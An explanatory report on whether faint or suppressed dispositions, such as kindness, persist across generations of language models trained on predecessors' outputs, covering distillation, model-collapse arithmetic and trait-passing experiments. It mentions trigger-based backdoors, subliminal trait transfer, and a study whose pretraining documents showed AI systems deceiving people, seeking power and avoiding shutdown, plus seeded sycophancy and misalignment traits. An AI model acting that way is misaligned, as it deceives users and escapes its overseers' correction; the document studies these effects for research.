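# Whether Suppressed Dispositions Survive When AI Models Are Trained on Earlier Models' Outputs

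## The question, and how one model's outputs train the next

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training begins with text written mostly by people, from which the model learns grammar, facts and human ways of behaving. It can learn, for instance, to console someone who is grieving or to side with a person who has no power. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, and a model could plausibly acquire a disposition to be kind to weaker parties from this text.

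Suppose developers then train the model to get results, such as working code, solved problems and closed sales. If kind replies score slightly worse than brisk ones, this training makes them rarer, perhaps until the model's ordinary outputs show no kindness. The disposition may remain dormant in the weights, or the training may have destroyed it. Next the developers use the model's outputs to train a successor, and the successor's outputs to train a third model. Does any of the kindness reach the third model? No published experiment appears to have followed a suppressed disposition of human origin through many generations of such training, so the answer has to be inferred from similar cases.

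People disagree about whether such a residue would matter. Some argue that even a very faint concern for weaker beings, worth a millionth of a powerful AI's resources or less, could lead it to leave humanity a tolerable existence, because doing so would require so little. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that a faint preference for "free people getting what they want" has many possible readings, that the AI's other preferences would distort it, and that few of the outcomes would be good for people. Others expect competition among AI systems to eliminate small preferences that use up resources before they affect any outcome. Experiments on succession cannot settle this dispute, but they bear on the prior question of whether any of the preference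 survives.

### Three stages of training

Developers start with pretraining, in which they cut a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The Chinese company Alibaba used more than 30 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models, according to its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The result is a base model, which can continue a text in a kind or cruel voice, depending on how the text begins.

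Supervised fine-tuning continues the same next-token training on a far smaller collection of prompts, each paired with a response the developers want. The model takes on the format and manner of an assistant at this stage.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of copying given ones. A test or a scoring model gives each answer a reward, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The Qwen team used only 3,995 problems in its reasoning stage, and its largest model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 70.1 to 85.1 within 170 training steps. This kind of reward has no term for kindness, so training changes kindness only where kind answers happen to score differently from others, or as a side effect of other changes to the same weights.

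### The routes between generations

The most direct route is for developers to start the successor from its predecessor's weights and train it further. The successor then keeps whatever those weights encode, whether or not it shows in the model's behavior, until the new training overwrites it.

A second route is sequence distillation, in which a teacher model writes responses and developers fine-tune a student model on them. The student is trained only on the tokens the teacher produced. DeepSeek used this method to pass on the abilities of its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on its reasoning data (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*). Those students' weights came from one model and their new training text from another. Developers also usually select among the teacher's responses. For Qwen3,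 the team generated candidate answers with an earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, and discarded those that were wrong, repetitive, apparently guessed or marked by shifts of style. Such a filter could remove the traces of a disposition from the training text even where the teacher still shows it.

A student can also learn from the teacher's full probabilities. At each position in a text, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and in logit distillation the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities (logits are the raw scores from which a model computes them). The student therefore also learns about tokens that the teacher could have chosen but did not. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that Google trained all its Gemma 3 models with distillation, both in pretraining and afterwards, when the teacher was a large instruction-tuned model.

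Preference scores carry much less from the older model to the student than written text does. The older model only grades the student's answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the student to give answers that score well. The Qwen team had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct score some of Qwen3's answers against a reference answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that, during training, judges its own answers on tasks that are hard to verify. A grader can only favour some of the answers that the student already gives, so dormant kindness in the grader could pass to the student only if the grader scored kind answers higher and the student sometimes produced them.

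Last, generated text enters the corpora on which later models pretrain. Developers add some of it deliberately, as when Qwen2.5 models generated trillions of tokens of textbooks, question-and-answer pairs and code for Qwen3's pretraining. More comes in from the web, where nobody tracks which model generated what, so a model can end up training on the outputs of a rival company's model. DeepSeek filters batches of auto-generated and templated pages out of its web data, citing the risk of model collapse, the degradation that can follow when models train repeatedly on generated text.

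Developers combine these routes. Qwen3 took pretraining text, fine-tuning answers and scores from three different sources among its predecessors, and its smaller versions then learned from its larger ones, first from their text and then from their output probabilities. If an old model and a new one share a habit, that alone does not show which route passed it on.

### Matching text and matching probabilities

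Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from its target. Write $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ of a response. Let $q_t(a)$ be the probability that the teacher gives to token $a$ at that position, in view of everything before it, and $\pi_t(a)$ the student's. For a response that the teacher has written, the loss in sequence distillation is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_t(y_t).$$

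Only the token $y_t$ that actually appears counts. Logit distillation replaces that single token with a sum over the whole vocabulary $V$, weighted by the teacher's probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}} = -\sum_t \sum_{a \in V} q_t(a) \log \pi_t(a).$$

Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) gives this second loss, per token, as the one its smaller models used.

On text that the teacher writes, the two losses agree on average over infinitely many samples, but real training sets are finite. Suppose that at some point in a conversation the teacher gives a kind phrase a probability of one in ten thousand. A student that learns from a thousand sampled responses to that conversation has about a 90% chance of never seeing the phrase, while one that receives the teacher's full probabilities gets that probability every time.

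The standard measure of distance between two such sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is asymmetric, so it comes in two directions:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \parallel \pi_t) = \sum_a q_t(a) \log \frac{q_t(a)}{\pi_t(a)}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_t \parallel q_t) = \sum_a \pi_t(a) \log \frac{\pi_t(a)}{q_t(a)}.$$

The first is forward KL, which averages over the teacher's probabilities, and the second is reverse KL, which averages over the student's. Song and Zheng (2026) show in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the logit loss above equals forward KL plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so reducing one reduces the other.

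An example with two outcomes makes the difference plain. Let the teacher answer kindly with probability 1% and neutrally with probability 99%, and compare four students (natural logarithms throughout):

| Student's probability of a kind answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.071 | 0.144 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.036 | 0.0095 |
| 0.0001% | 0.082 | 0.0100 |

Both measures are zero when the student matches the teacher, so a student that can match exactly has the same target either way. The measures differ when the student falls short. As the student's probability of giving the kind answer approaches zero, forward KL grows without limit. Reverse KL levels off at about 0.01, because it weights each outcome by the student's own probability, and an outcome that the student has dropped has almost no weight. Reverse KL is much higher for a student that gives the kind answer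 ten times too often than for one that never gives it.

The same asymmetry shows up in whole models. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) describes forward KL as covering all of a teacher's plausible continuations, and warns that reverse KL may concentrate the student on a few of them. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that forward KL raised the spread of the student's probabilities and reverse KL lowered it, with every teacher tested. The experiments measured overall spread and did not track any particular rare behaviour, though a narrower distribution is less likely to produce one.

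### When the student writes the text

A student that trains only on its teacher's text gets no guidance on what to do after its own mistakes, since the teacher's text never contains them. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write a response and the teacher supply its probabilities at each position. Developers usually pair the method with reverse KL, although *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out that who writes the text and which direction the divergence runs are separate choices. The direction of the divergence seems to matter more for variety. In the entropy experiments, letting the student write widened its distribution slightly, but the divergence had an effect two to three times as large.

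The teacher scores only text that the student produces, which limits how well this method can teach a disposition that the student lacks. If the student never begins a kind reply, the teacher's probabilities for how such a reply would continue never enter the training. Some versions that need less compute limit the training signal further by scoring only the token that the student chose. Song and Zheng explain that an alternative token then gets little direct correction if the teacher prefers it but the student gives it almost no probability.

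Even methods that compare probabilities often leave out the improbable tokens. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses only the top 16 tokens at each position. Gemma 3's developers sampled 256 tokens per position from a vocabulary of about 262,000, favouring those to which the teacher gave higher probabilities, and set the target for the rest to zero. DeepSeek-V4's developers kept the whole vocabulary, mainly because estimates that needed fewer resources made training unstable. So the methods that technical reports call "logit distillation" can have rather different effects on behaviour that depends on improbable tokens.

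These methods are now common practice. Alibaba trained Qwen3's smaller models first on their teachers' text and then on-policy to match the probabilities of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. This took about a tenth of the computing time of the full four-stage training. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two-step recipe for Alibaba's vision models. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist teachers and merged them into one student by on-policy distillation with reverse KL. This step replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous recipe.

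### Suppression, removal and the relearning test

When a model stops showing a behaviour, researchers cannot tell from its outputs alone whether the behaviour is gone. They usually check with a relearning test, in which they briefly fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour and measure how fast it returns. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) run the test at several learning rates, which set the size of each training step. They use the strongest recovery as their result, so that a badly chosen rate cannot make a behaviour look more thoroughly lost than it is.

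Any capable model can learn a new behaviour given enough examples, so the result has to be compared with that of a model that never had the behaviour. If the first model recovers the behaviour with much less training than the second needs to learn it, the earlier training only suppressed it. If both need about the same amount, the earlier training removed it. Many cases will fall in between, and for those it makes more sense to ask how much less training the first model needs.

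A comparison model is hard to build for kindness. Lee and colleagues worked with Korean text and with multiplication and division, which experimenters can leave out of a training corpus fairly cleanly, but nobody knows how to remove kindness from human writing and leave the rest intact. The test is also limited because a fast recovery shows only that something in the weights makes the behaviour easy to restore, and that something may not influence what the model currently does.

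### Rare, conditional and never shown

Discussions of hidden dispositions tend to run together three different situations.

In one case, the behaviour is rare whatever the prompt. For example, a model might answer kindly in one of every thousand replies. Sampled text includes kind replies about as often as the model produces them, so a large enough sample will contain some. The risk over many generations is that a small sample contains none, and later models are never trained on the behaviour.

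A model with trigger-dependent behaviour may also answer kindly once in a thousand replies, because it is kind whenever a certain cue appears and one prompt in a thousand contains the cue. If the prompts used to generate the training data lack the cue, even a million responses will contain no example of the behaviour. Experimenters often build such cases on purpose, as backdoors. Mansurov and colleagues, for example, trained models to refuse requests that contained a particular word or number. A natural version might be a model that is kind to users who mention an illness and brisk with everyone else.

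The remaining case is a behaviour that the weights encode but the model never shows under any input that anyone is likely to try. In a clear example, Lee and colleagues trained a model until its outputs were practically identical to those of a model that had never learned a particular skill, yet it still relearned the skill much faster than the other model learned it. Copying the trained model's weights would pass on this head start. It is less clear whether training on its text could do the same, since nothing in the text displays the skill. It may be possible, because in experiments on subliminal learning, student models have picked up a teacher's traits from data with no visible connection to those traits, mostly when teacher and student started from the same weights.

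## Repeated training on generated data and the loss of rare behaviour

The easiest of these situations to study is one where a behaviour is rare whatever the prompt, because researchers can count how often it occurs in each generation of models. Researchers studying model collapse have done this since 2023, mostly with rare words, facts and kinds of image. None of the experiments below tracked kindness across generations, but the arithmetic of how a rare word disappears applies to any output that a model produces at some rate.

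### The 2024 experiments

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, brought the idea to a wide audience and described two phases of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of a distribution, meaning its improbable outcomes. In late collapse, the model's outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often have much less variety.

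Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They split the collection into blocks of 64 tokens and fine-tuned the model on them. The model then read each block and wrote the next 64 tokens, producing a corpus as large as the original. The next model trained on that corpus and wrote another, and so on for nine generations. They ran the sequence five times.

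The measure was perplexity, which expresses how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained on generated text alone, it rose by 20 to 28 points. In a second version, each generation also received a random 10% of the original data and trained for twice as many passes, and performance fell only slightly.

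The samples also changed. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph on revival architecture, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Over the generations, the text contained more sequences that the original model would have been likely to produce, but also a growing share that it would never have produced. The later models were therefore both losing rare material and introducing new errors.

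Several features of the design make it hard to tell how much of this came from repeated training itself. The models wrote with beam search, which keeps only the few most probable partial continuations at each step, so the generated text would have favoured probable wording even without repeated training. Human text also entered at every generation, because each model wrote its continuations from the original blocks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that in an earlier version of the experiment perplexity rose, fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. They found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers and show that the same result can count as collapse under one definition and stability under another. The relevant definition for a suppressed disposition is the disappearance of rare content, which can happen while a model's average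 performance holds up.

### How chance removes a rare behaviour

Suppose a teacher shows a behaviour in a fraction $p$ of its replies, and developers sample $n$ replies independently to train a student. The probability that the behaviour is absent from all of them is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

With $p = 0.00001$ and $n = 100{,}000$, the developers would get one example on average, and the chance that they get none is about 0.37.

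Now let the student reproduce exactly the rate it saw, and let its replies train the next student. If the behaviour occurred $K_t$ times in the data of generation $t$, the next dataset contains it $K_{t+1}$ times, where

$$K_{t+1} \sim \text{Binomial}\left(n, \frac{K_t}{n}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[K_{t+1} \mid K_t] = K_t.$$

The behaviour's expected count stays the same from one generation to the next, so any decline is due to chance. But once the count reaches zero it stays there, because a student that has never seen the behaviour never produces it. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, points out that this is the Wright–Fisher process, a standard model of how gene variants that are neither helpful nor harmful spread or die out by chance.

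A behaviour's average rate can stay constant even though the behaviour is usually lost for good, because the average runs over many possible successions of models. The behaviour vanishes in nearly all of them and becomes far more common than it was in a very few. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* that if models are trained on generated data alone for enough generations, a single outcome always takes over, and the chance of any particular outcome doing so equals its original probability. A behaviour with a rate of one in 100,000 would therefore take over in one succession out of 100,000 and disappear from the rest.

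How soon it disappears depends on how often it occurred at the start. Each occurrence leaves one copy in the next dataset on average, sometimes none and sometimes several. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out the consequences. If an item occurs $\lambda$ times in the first dataset, the probability that it is still present after $k$ rounds of resampling is close to

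$$1 - e^{-\lambda g_k}, \qquad g_1 = 1, \quad g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}.$$

The number $g_k$ always lies between $1/k$ and $3/k$. The formula gives these chances of survival:

| Occurrences in the first dataset | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 86% |

The number of generations an item lasts is therefore roughly proportional to its initial count. Schaeffer and colleagues use a related result to argue that total collapse, in which only one outcome remains, is not a practical danger, because it would take trillions of models with the amount of text now available. Something that occurred only once or twice could still be lost quickly. A faint disposition would be near the top of the table unless the developers sampled a very large number of replies.

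Larger samples in later generations also help. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) treats repeated training as a random walk, in which each round moves the model's estimate by a random step that shrinks as the sample grows. With samples of constant size, the steps add up without limit. In one of the paper's examples, doubling the amount of generated data each generation keeps the total error to at most twice the error from the real data alone. In general, the sample size has to grow faster than linearly with the number of generations to keep the error bounded, and faster still if the training method is biased.

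Real networks have such biases. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares trained networks with the Wright–Fisher process and reports that they behave like that process with an added bias, which has a direction and a measurable size. A bias that recurs in each generation can steadily raise or lower the rate of a behaviour until the models show what the learner's initial bias favours.

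### Sampling below a temperature of one

In practice, developers often have the teacher write at a low temperature, a setting that makes probable tokens more probable than the model's own estimates and improbable ones less so. At temperature $T$, the sampler raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For a choice between two outcomes, this raises the odds to the power $1/T$:

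$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}.$$

If the student learns the new rate and its own text is sampled at the same temperature, the exponent applies again. If a model answers kindly 1% of the time (odds of 1 to 99) and the temperature is 0.7, the odds of a kind answer are about 1 to 709 in the first student's training text, 1 to 11,800 in the second's and 1 to 658,000 in the third's. Unlike the chance loss above, this loss is systematic, so a larger sample doesn't prevent it. A behaviour that starts above 50% becomes more dominant instead.

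The two-way calculation is only a rough guide, because real models apply temperature to each token, not to kindness as a whole, so the effect depends on wording. For example, a model might begin 10% of its replies kindly, with ten different first words at 1% each, and begin all its brisk replies with the same word. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which reduces the kind openings to about 0.12% in total. If they were a single outcome with a probability of 10%, they would fall only to 1.2%. If instead the kind replies share one opening at 10% and the brisk replies are spread over ninety openings at 1% each, the same temperature raises kind openings to about 53%. Low temperature therefore favours behaviour expressed in a stock phrase, and would tend to make a disposition rarer if its wording varies from person to person.

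Other common settings remove improbable tokens altogether. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens at each position, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that low temperatures and tight top-k or top-p limits cut rare events out of the generated corpus before the next model trains on it. If all kind openings fall below the cutoff, their rate in the training text drops to zero immediately, however many replies the developers collect.

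### Replacing old data or keeping it

The calculations so far assume that each generation trains only on text from the previous one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when the old data remain. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size. In one condition the new stories replaced the old ones, and in the other they were added to the old ones. The table gives the loss (lower is better) of their smallest model, which has 9 million weights, on stories outside its training data.

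| Training data for later generations | Temperature | 1st model | 4th model | 10th model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced each time | 1.0 | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Replaced each time | 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Replaced by ever larger generated sets | 1.0 | 1.82 | 2.18 | not reported |
| Accumulated | 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | not reported |
| Accumulated | 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | not reported |

When data were replaced, the lower temperature did far more damage, as expected from the calculation above. Accumulation prevented the damage at both temperatures. The fact that accumulation gives later models more data in total cannot fully explain this, because models still got worse when purely generated sets grew at the same rate. For a simple linear model, the researchers proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if data are replaced, but stays below $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64)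 times its first-generation value if data accumulate.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider replacement unrealistic because nobody deletes the internet after training a model. This is a strong objection for pretraining, which they have in mind, but other stages of training resemble replacement more closely. Developers who fine-tune a new assistant on the latest teacher's answers may well leave out answers they collected from older teachers. Even for pretraining, Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare content to disappear, and they say nobody knows how much or how quickly.

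Accumulation also offers less protection when developers select the data. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, analysed a model that draws samples from a bell-shaped distribution and, in each generation, keeps only those closest to a preferred target. Although all earlier data stay in the training set, the average moves to the target and the variety shrinks towards zero as a power of the number of generations. The original data make up an ever smaller share of the total. Developers who prefer brisk answers in every generation would be applying this sort of selection, so an archive of old text might only slow the decline of kindness.

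A filter's effect depends on what it favours. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained successions of trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After twelve generations on generated text alone, 20% of the rare words remained. Discarding a random half of the samples each time did not change that figure. A filter that favoured text resembling a human reference set left 2%, and one that favoured rare words left 56%, although the resulting models predicted real text worse. Riis likewise distinguishes loss by chance from selection and shows that selecting for quality or novelty can preserve structure that unfiltered copying would erode. Developers who valued kindness could therefore preserve it by selecting for it.

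### Forecasting which rare behaviour disappears

For simple models, the chance process predicts the loss well. Le's forecast used only the word frequencies and had no adjustable parameters, and after twelve generations it was never off by more than 0.007 in the share of rare words that remained. The forecast was less accurate for OPT-125m, the model from the 2024 experiments. Le sampled text from the model at temperature 1 without human prompts and started each generation from the original pretrained weights. After ten generations, 59% of the rare words remained, compared with the 33% the chance process predicted. Le suggests that the pretrained weights were supplying words that had dropped out of the training text.

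That explanation would matter a great deal for dispositions of human origin. Suppose a company trains each new assistant from the same base model, using the previous assistant's answers. Kindness could disappear from the answers but remain available in the base model, and whether the new assistant showed it would depend on the fine-tuning. If every model started from random weights instead, the only other source of kindness would be whatever human text was in its training data.

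Researchers can also miss this loss if they look only at overall figures. *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) followed two small Qwen2.5 models through four generations of training on generated medical answers. Some measures of quality did not fall, but accuracy on the names of diseases and chemicals did, as did the share of statements supported by the supplied medical text.

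*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) gives a sharper example with images of clothing. After six generations, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Random disturbance of the training data had pushed other items into the category while scattering the clear examples. A disposition could be lost in a similar way if models kept using polite phrases as often through several generations but stopped doing anything considerate.

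Zhang and colleagues also forecast such losses without running whole successions. They trained many models for a single generation, measured how each responded to the mix of common and rare examples in its data, and chained the results together mathematically to predict how likely the core of a rare group was to fall below half its original share after six generations. For nine of ten simple learners, the forecasts differed from the outcomes of real successions by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, whose behaviour changed from one generation to the next, the error was 16.4 points. The models were tiny and each trained on only 128 examples, so the method is still far from producing comparable forecasts for large language models. But it suggests that developers might learn something from one generation of training about whether a rare behaviour will last, provided that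 later generations respond in the same way.

### Renewal from human text

Most models continue to train on some human text, so a behaviour that has disappeared can come back. In Le's experiments on Darwin, replacing 10% of each generation's text with fresh human text raised the share of rare words that remained after twelve generations from 20% to 49%. The share was 75% with 30% human text and 86% with 50%. The 10% portion contained only 15% of the rare words, so it could not account for the 49% alone. The rest came from copying, which preserved words that human text had supplied in earlier generations.

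Suppression weakens the copying. A small model makes the effect visible. Let a share $h$ of each generation's training data be human text, in which the behaviour occurs at rate $q$. Let the rest come from the previous model, and let suppression multiply the rate at which that model shows the behaviour by $s$, a number between 0 and 1. If $r_t$ is the rate in the training data of generation $t$, then

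$$r_{t+1} = hq + (1-h)\,s\,r_t.$$

The rate stops changing when $r_{t+1} = r_t$. Solving for that value gives

$$r^* = \frac{hq}{1-(1-h)s}.$$

If suppression removes nine tenths of the behaviour in every generation, then $s = 0.1$. With half the data from humans, the rate settles at $0.5q/0.95$, or about $0.53q$. With 1% human data, it settles at $0.01q/0.901$, or about $0.011q$. The following table shows the rate for other combinations, as a fraction of $q$.

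| Share of the behaviour that suppression leaves | 50% human text | 10% human text | 1% human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (no suppression) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.092 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.020 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.011 |

Without suppression, even 1% of human text eventually brings the rate back to the human level, although halving any gap takes about 69 generations. With suppression, the rate depends heavily on the amount of human text. If there is none, the rate is multiplied by $s$ each generation, so for $s = 0.1$ it falls to a hundred-thousandth of its starting value in five generations.

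These are the rates in the training data. After suppression, the models show the behaviour at $s$ times those rates. For $s = 0.1$, that is about $0.053q$ with 50% human text and $0.0011q$ with 1%.

The formula also shows where the behaviour comes from. With $s = 0.1$ and half the data human, fresh human text accounts for $0.5q$ of the $0.53q$, and the previous model accounts for the rest. Under strong suppression, then, a tenth-generation model might have some kindness, but it would have learned nearly all of it from fresh human text. This may not matter to someone asking only whether kindness persists, but it matters a good deal to someone who hopes the first model's kindness will be passed on after human text runs short.

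The model is an illustration, and no one has fitted it to a disposition. Le's equation for the share of words or facts retained across a succession of models has the same form, with copying fidelity in place of $s$, and it performed well in simple cases. Dispositions are harder to model, partly because the formula treats a line of human fiction and an assistant's reply as interchangeable evidence about how to behave. A language model can instead learn that characters in novels are kind and that assistants are brisk. A large share of human text in pretraining would then renew its knowledge of kindness without changing the assistant's manner. The rate $q$ may also change, for instance if people start to write more like the models they use.

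### Text about AI and later behaviour

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether pretraining text affects how a model behaves as an assistant. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion tokens of mostly longer or higher-quality material, varying only the text about AI systems. One model received the ordinary mixture, and another received the same mixture with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more models, the researchers added generated documents, such as news articles, stories and textbook chapters, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving well in one model's set and deceiving people, seeking power or avoiding being shut down in the other's.

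The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of short scenarios, each with one acceptable and one harmful option. The ordinary model chose the harmful option 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. The model with added documents about bad conduct chose it 51% of the time, and the model with added documents about good conduct 9%. Many of the added documents described situations like those in the questions. On questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, the documents about good conduct reduced harmful choices from 40% to 6%, while those about bad conduct had no effect.

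All the models then went through the same post-training, on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good conduct chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Post-training had narrowed the gap from 36 points to 25. The effect of the bad examples did not last in the same way, since the model trained on them chose the harmful option less often than the ordinary model after post-training.

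The timing of the documents about good conduct had a fairly small effect. When the researchers added them only in the last 1% of base-model training, the model made harmful choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents had been present throughout. A modest amount of suitable text late in pretraining might therefore restore a disposition that earlier generations had lost. Other language models had written the documents, so in this case generated text passed on good conduct by describing it. An older model that no longer behaved kindly could perhaps still write about AI systems that do, and its successors could learn from that text.

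These results do not settle whether good conduct survives training that works against it. Most of the post-training data covered general chat, science and following instructions. The small portion devoted to safety dealt mainly with misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, and the researchers did not set out to train the good conduct away. They also left out reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the kind of training most likely to favour efficiency over kindness. The models were small by current standards, the researchers trained each variant only once, and the test had models choose between two written options rather than act over many steps. The most important limitation for a succession of models is that the researchers followed the effect through only one generation.

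### Behaviour with no rate to lose

The calculations above depend on how often a behaviour occurs. Sampling can miss a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 replies, and low temperature can make it rarer. A dormant disposition may not show up in any reply. With $p = 0$, the formula gives certain absence from the text of every dataset, but these models of collapse have no term for whether the disposition remains in the weights. The same is true of behaviour that depends on a trigger, when the prompts don't include that trigger.

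An image experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues shows that a model's outputs can greatly understate what its weights retain. They trained a succession of models on photographs of faces, using a type of network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. When they added each generation's images to the existing data, later models seldom generated faces with glasses or other accessories, but could still accurately reconstruct a real photograph of someone wearing glasses or a hat. Counting glasses in the generated images would therefore have greatly overstated what these models had lost. When each generation's images replaced the last, later models lost the ability to reconstruct such photographs too, and could represent only a single kind of face.

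## Seven traits passed down a chain of fine-tuned models

Dispositions are harder to count than rare words or photographs of bags because they can show in many wordings. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) studied dispositions directly. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers gave a language model one of seven traits, then trained a succession of models, each on text from the one before. In most runs, the trait stayed at about the same strength or weakened with repeated fine-tuning.

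### The traits and the chain

| Trait | How a model with the trait behaved |
|---|---|
| Bliss | Wrote in a mystical, effusive tone |
| Lucky | Gave superstitiously optimistic advice |
| Hopelessness | Dismissed its own advice as useless |
| Sycophancy | Praised any decision, such as a user's plan to replace all their books with rocks |
| Misalignment | Gave harmful advice, such as putting a whole work bonus into one start-up |
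| Misanthropy | Expressed contempt for human nature |
| NVIDIA bear | Was pessimistic about the chipmaker's shares |

To seed a trait, the researchers fine-tuned an ordinary model on a small set of examples written by a language model. Call the ordinary model $M_0$. The seeded model then answered open-ended requests for advice about work, health and everyday decisions, and its answers became the first dataset, $D_1$. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of $M_0$ on those answers, had the new model answer more requests, and repeated the process:

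$$M_j = \text{FineTune}(M_0, D_j), \qquad D_{j+1} \sim M_j.$$

Because each generation started again from $M_0$, only the text could carry the trait forward.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each generation's answers to 12 questions per trait, rating both trait strength and coherence from 1 to 100. For the NVIDIA bear trait, it scored general caution instead, because the researchers thought a view about one company was too narrow to last through many generations. They counted a trait as amplified if its score in any generation from the fourth onwards was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

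The traits were visible in the training data. A model with the bliss trait wrote blissful answers, and the next model trained on them. The study therefore tests whether models inherit traits that earlier models express. Nobody tried to suppress the traits, which came from generated examples rather than human text. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, ran a similar chain for a liking for owls, using data that contained only numbers, which makes it a case of subliminal learning.

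### Persistence, decay and occasional growth

Whether a trait lasted depended largely on the amount of training text. When copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, trained on 250 or 1,000 blissful answers per generation, the bliss score stayed roughly level. In longer runs, the trait lasted for at least 20 generations if the seeded model had trained on enough examples. With only a few dozen answers per generation, traits often faded.

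A trait's score can stay level over 20 generations only if each generation copies the trait very accurately. If each one lost 5% of the trait's strength, only 36% would remain. Traits seem to have faded in the smaller runs because a few dozen examples were too few for a fresh copy of $M_0$ to learn them at full strength. Chance loss in sampling is a poor explanation, because a strongly seeded trait appears in a large share of the answers.

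A few of the small runs had the opposite result. The lucky trait grew when the seeded model had trained on 24 examples and each later generation on 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth generation. Chance is the more likely explanation, since there is no obvious reason why two extra examples of a trait should destroy it. When the researchers repeated runs in which the lucky trait had grown, using the same seeded model but new random choices in the later steps, it did not grow in any of 20 attempts.

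Across all traits, 43 of 170 such repeats showed growth, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When the researchers also retrained the seeded model, only one in 170 showed growth. This probably understates how often an established trait would grow, because many of the retrained models never acquired the trait properly. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples raised the seeded model's score from 5 to 40 (the lowest and middle of the researchers' five target levels), and two more examples raised it past 80. When so few examples make such a difference, a different random order of training can determine whether the seeded model has any trait to pass on.

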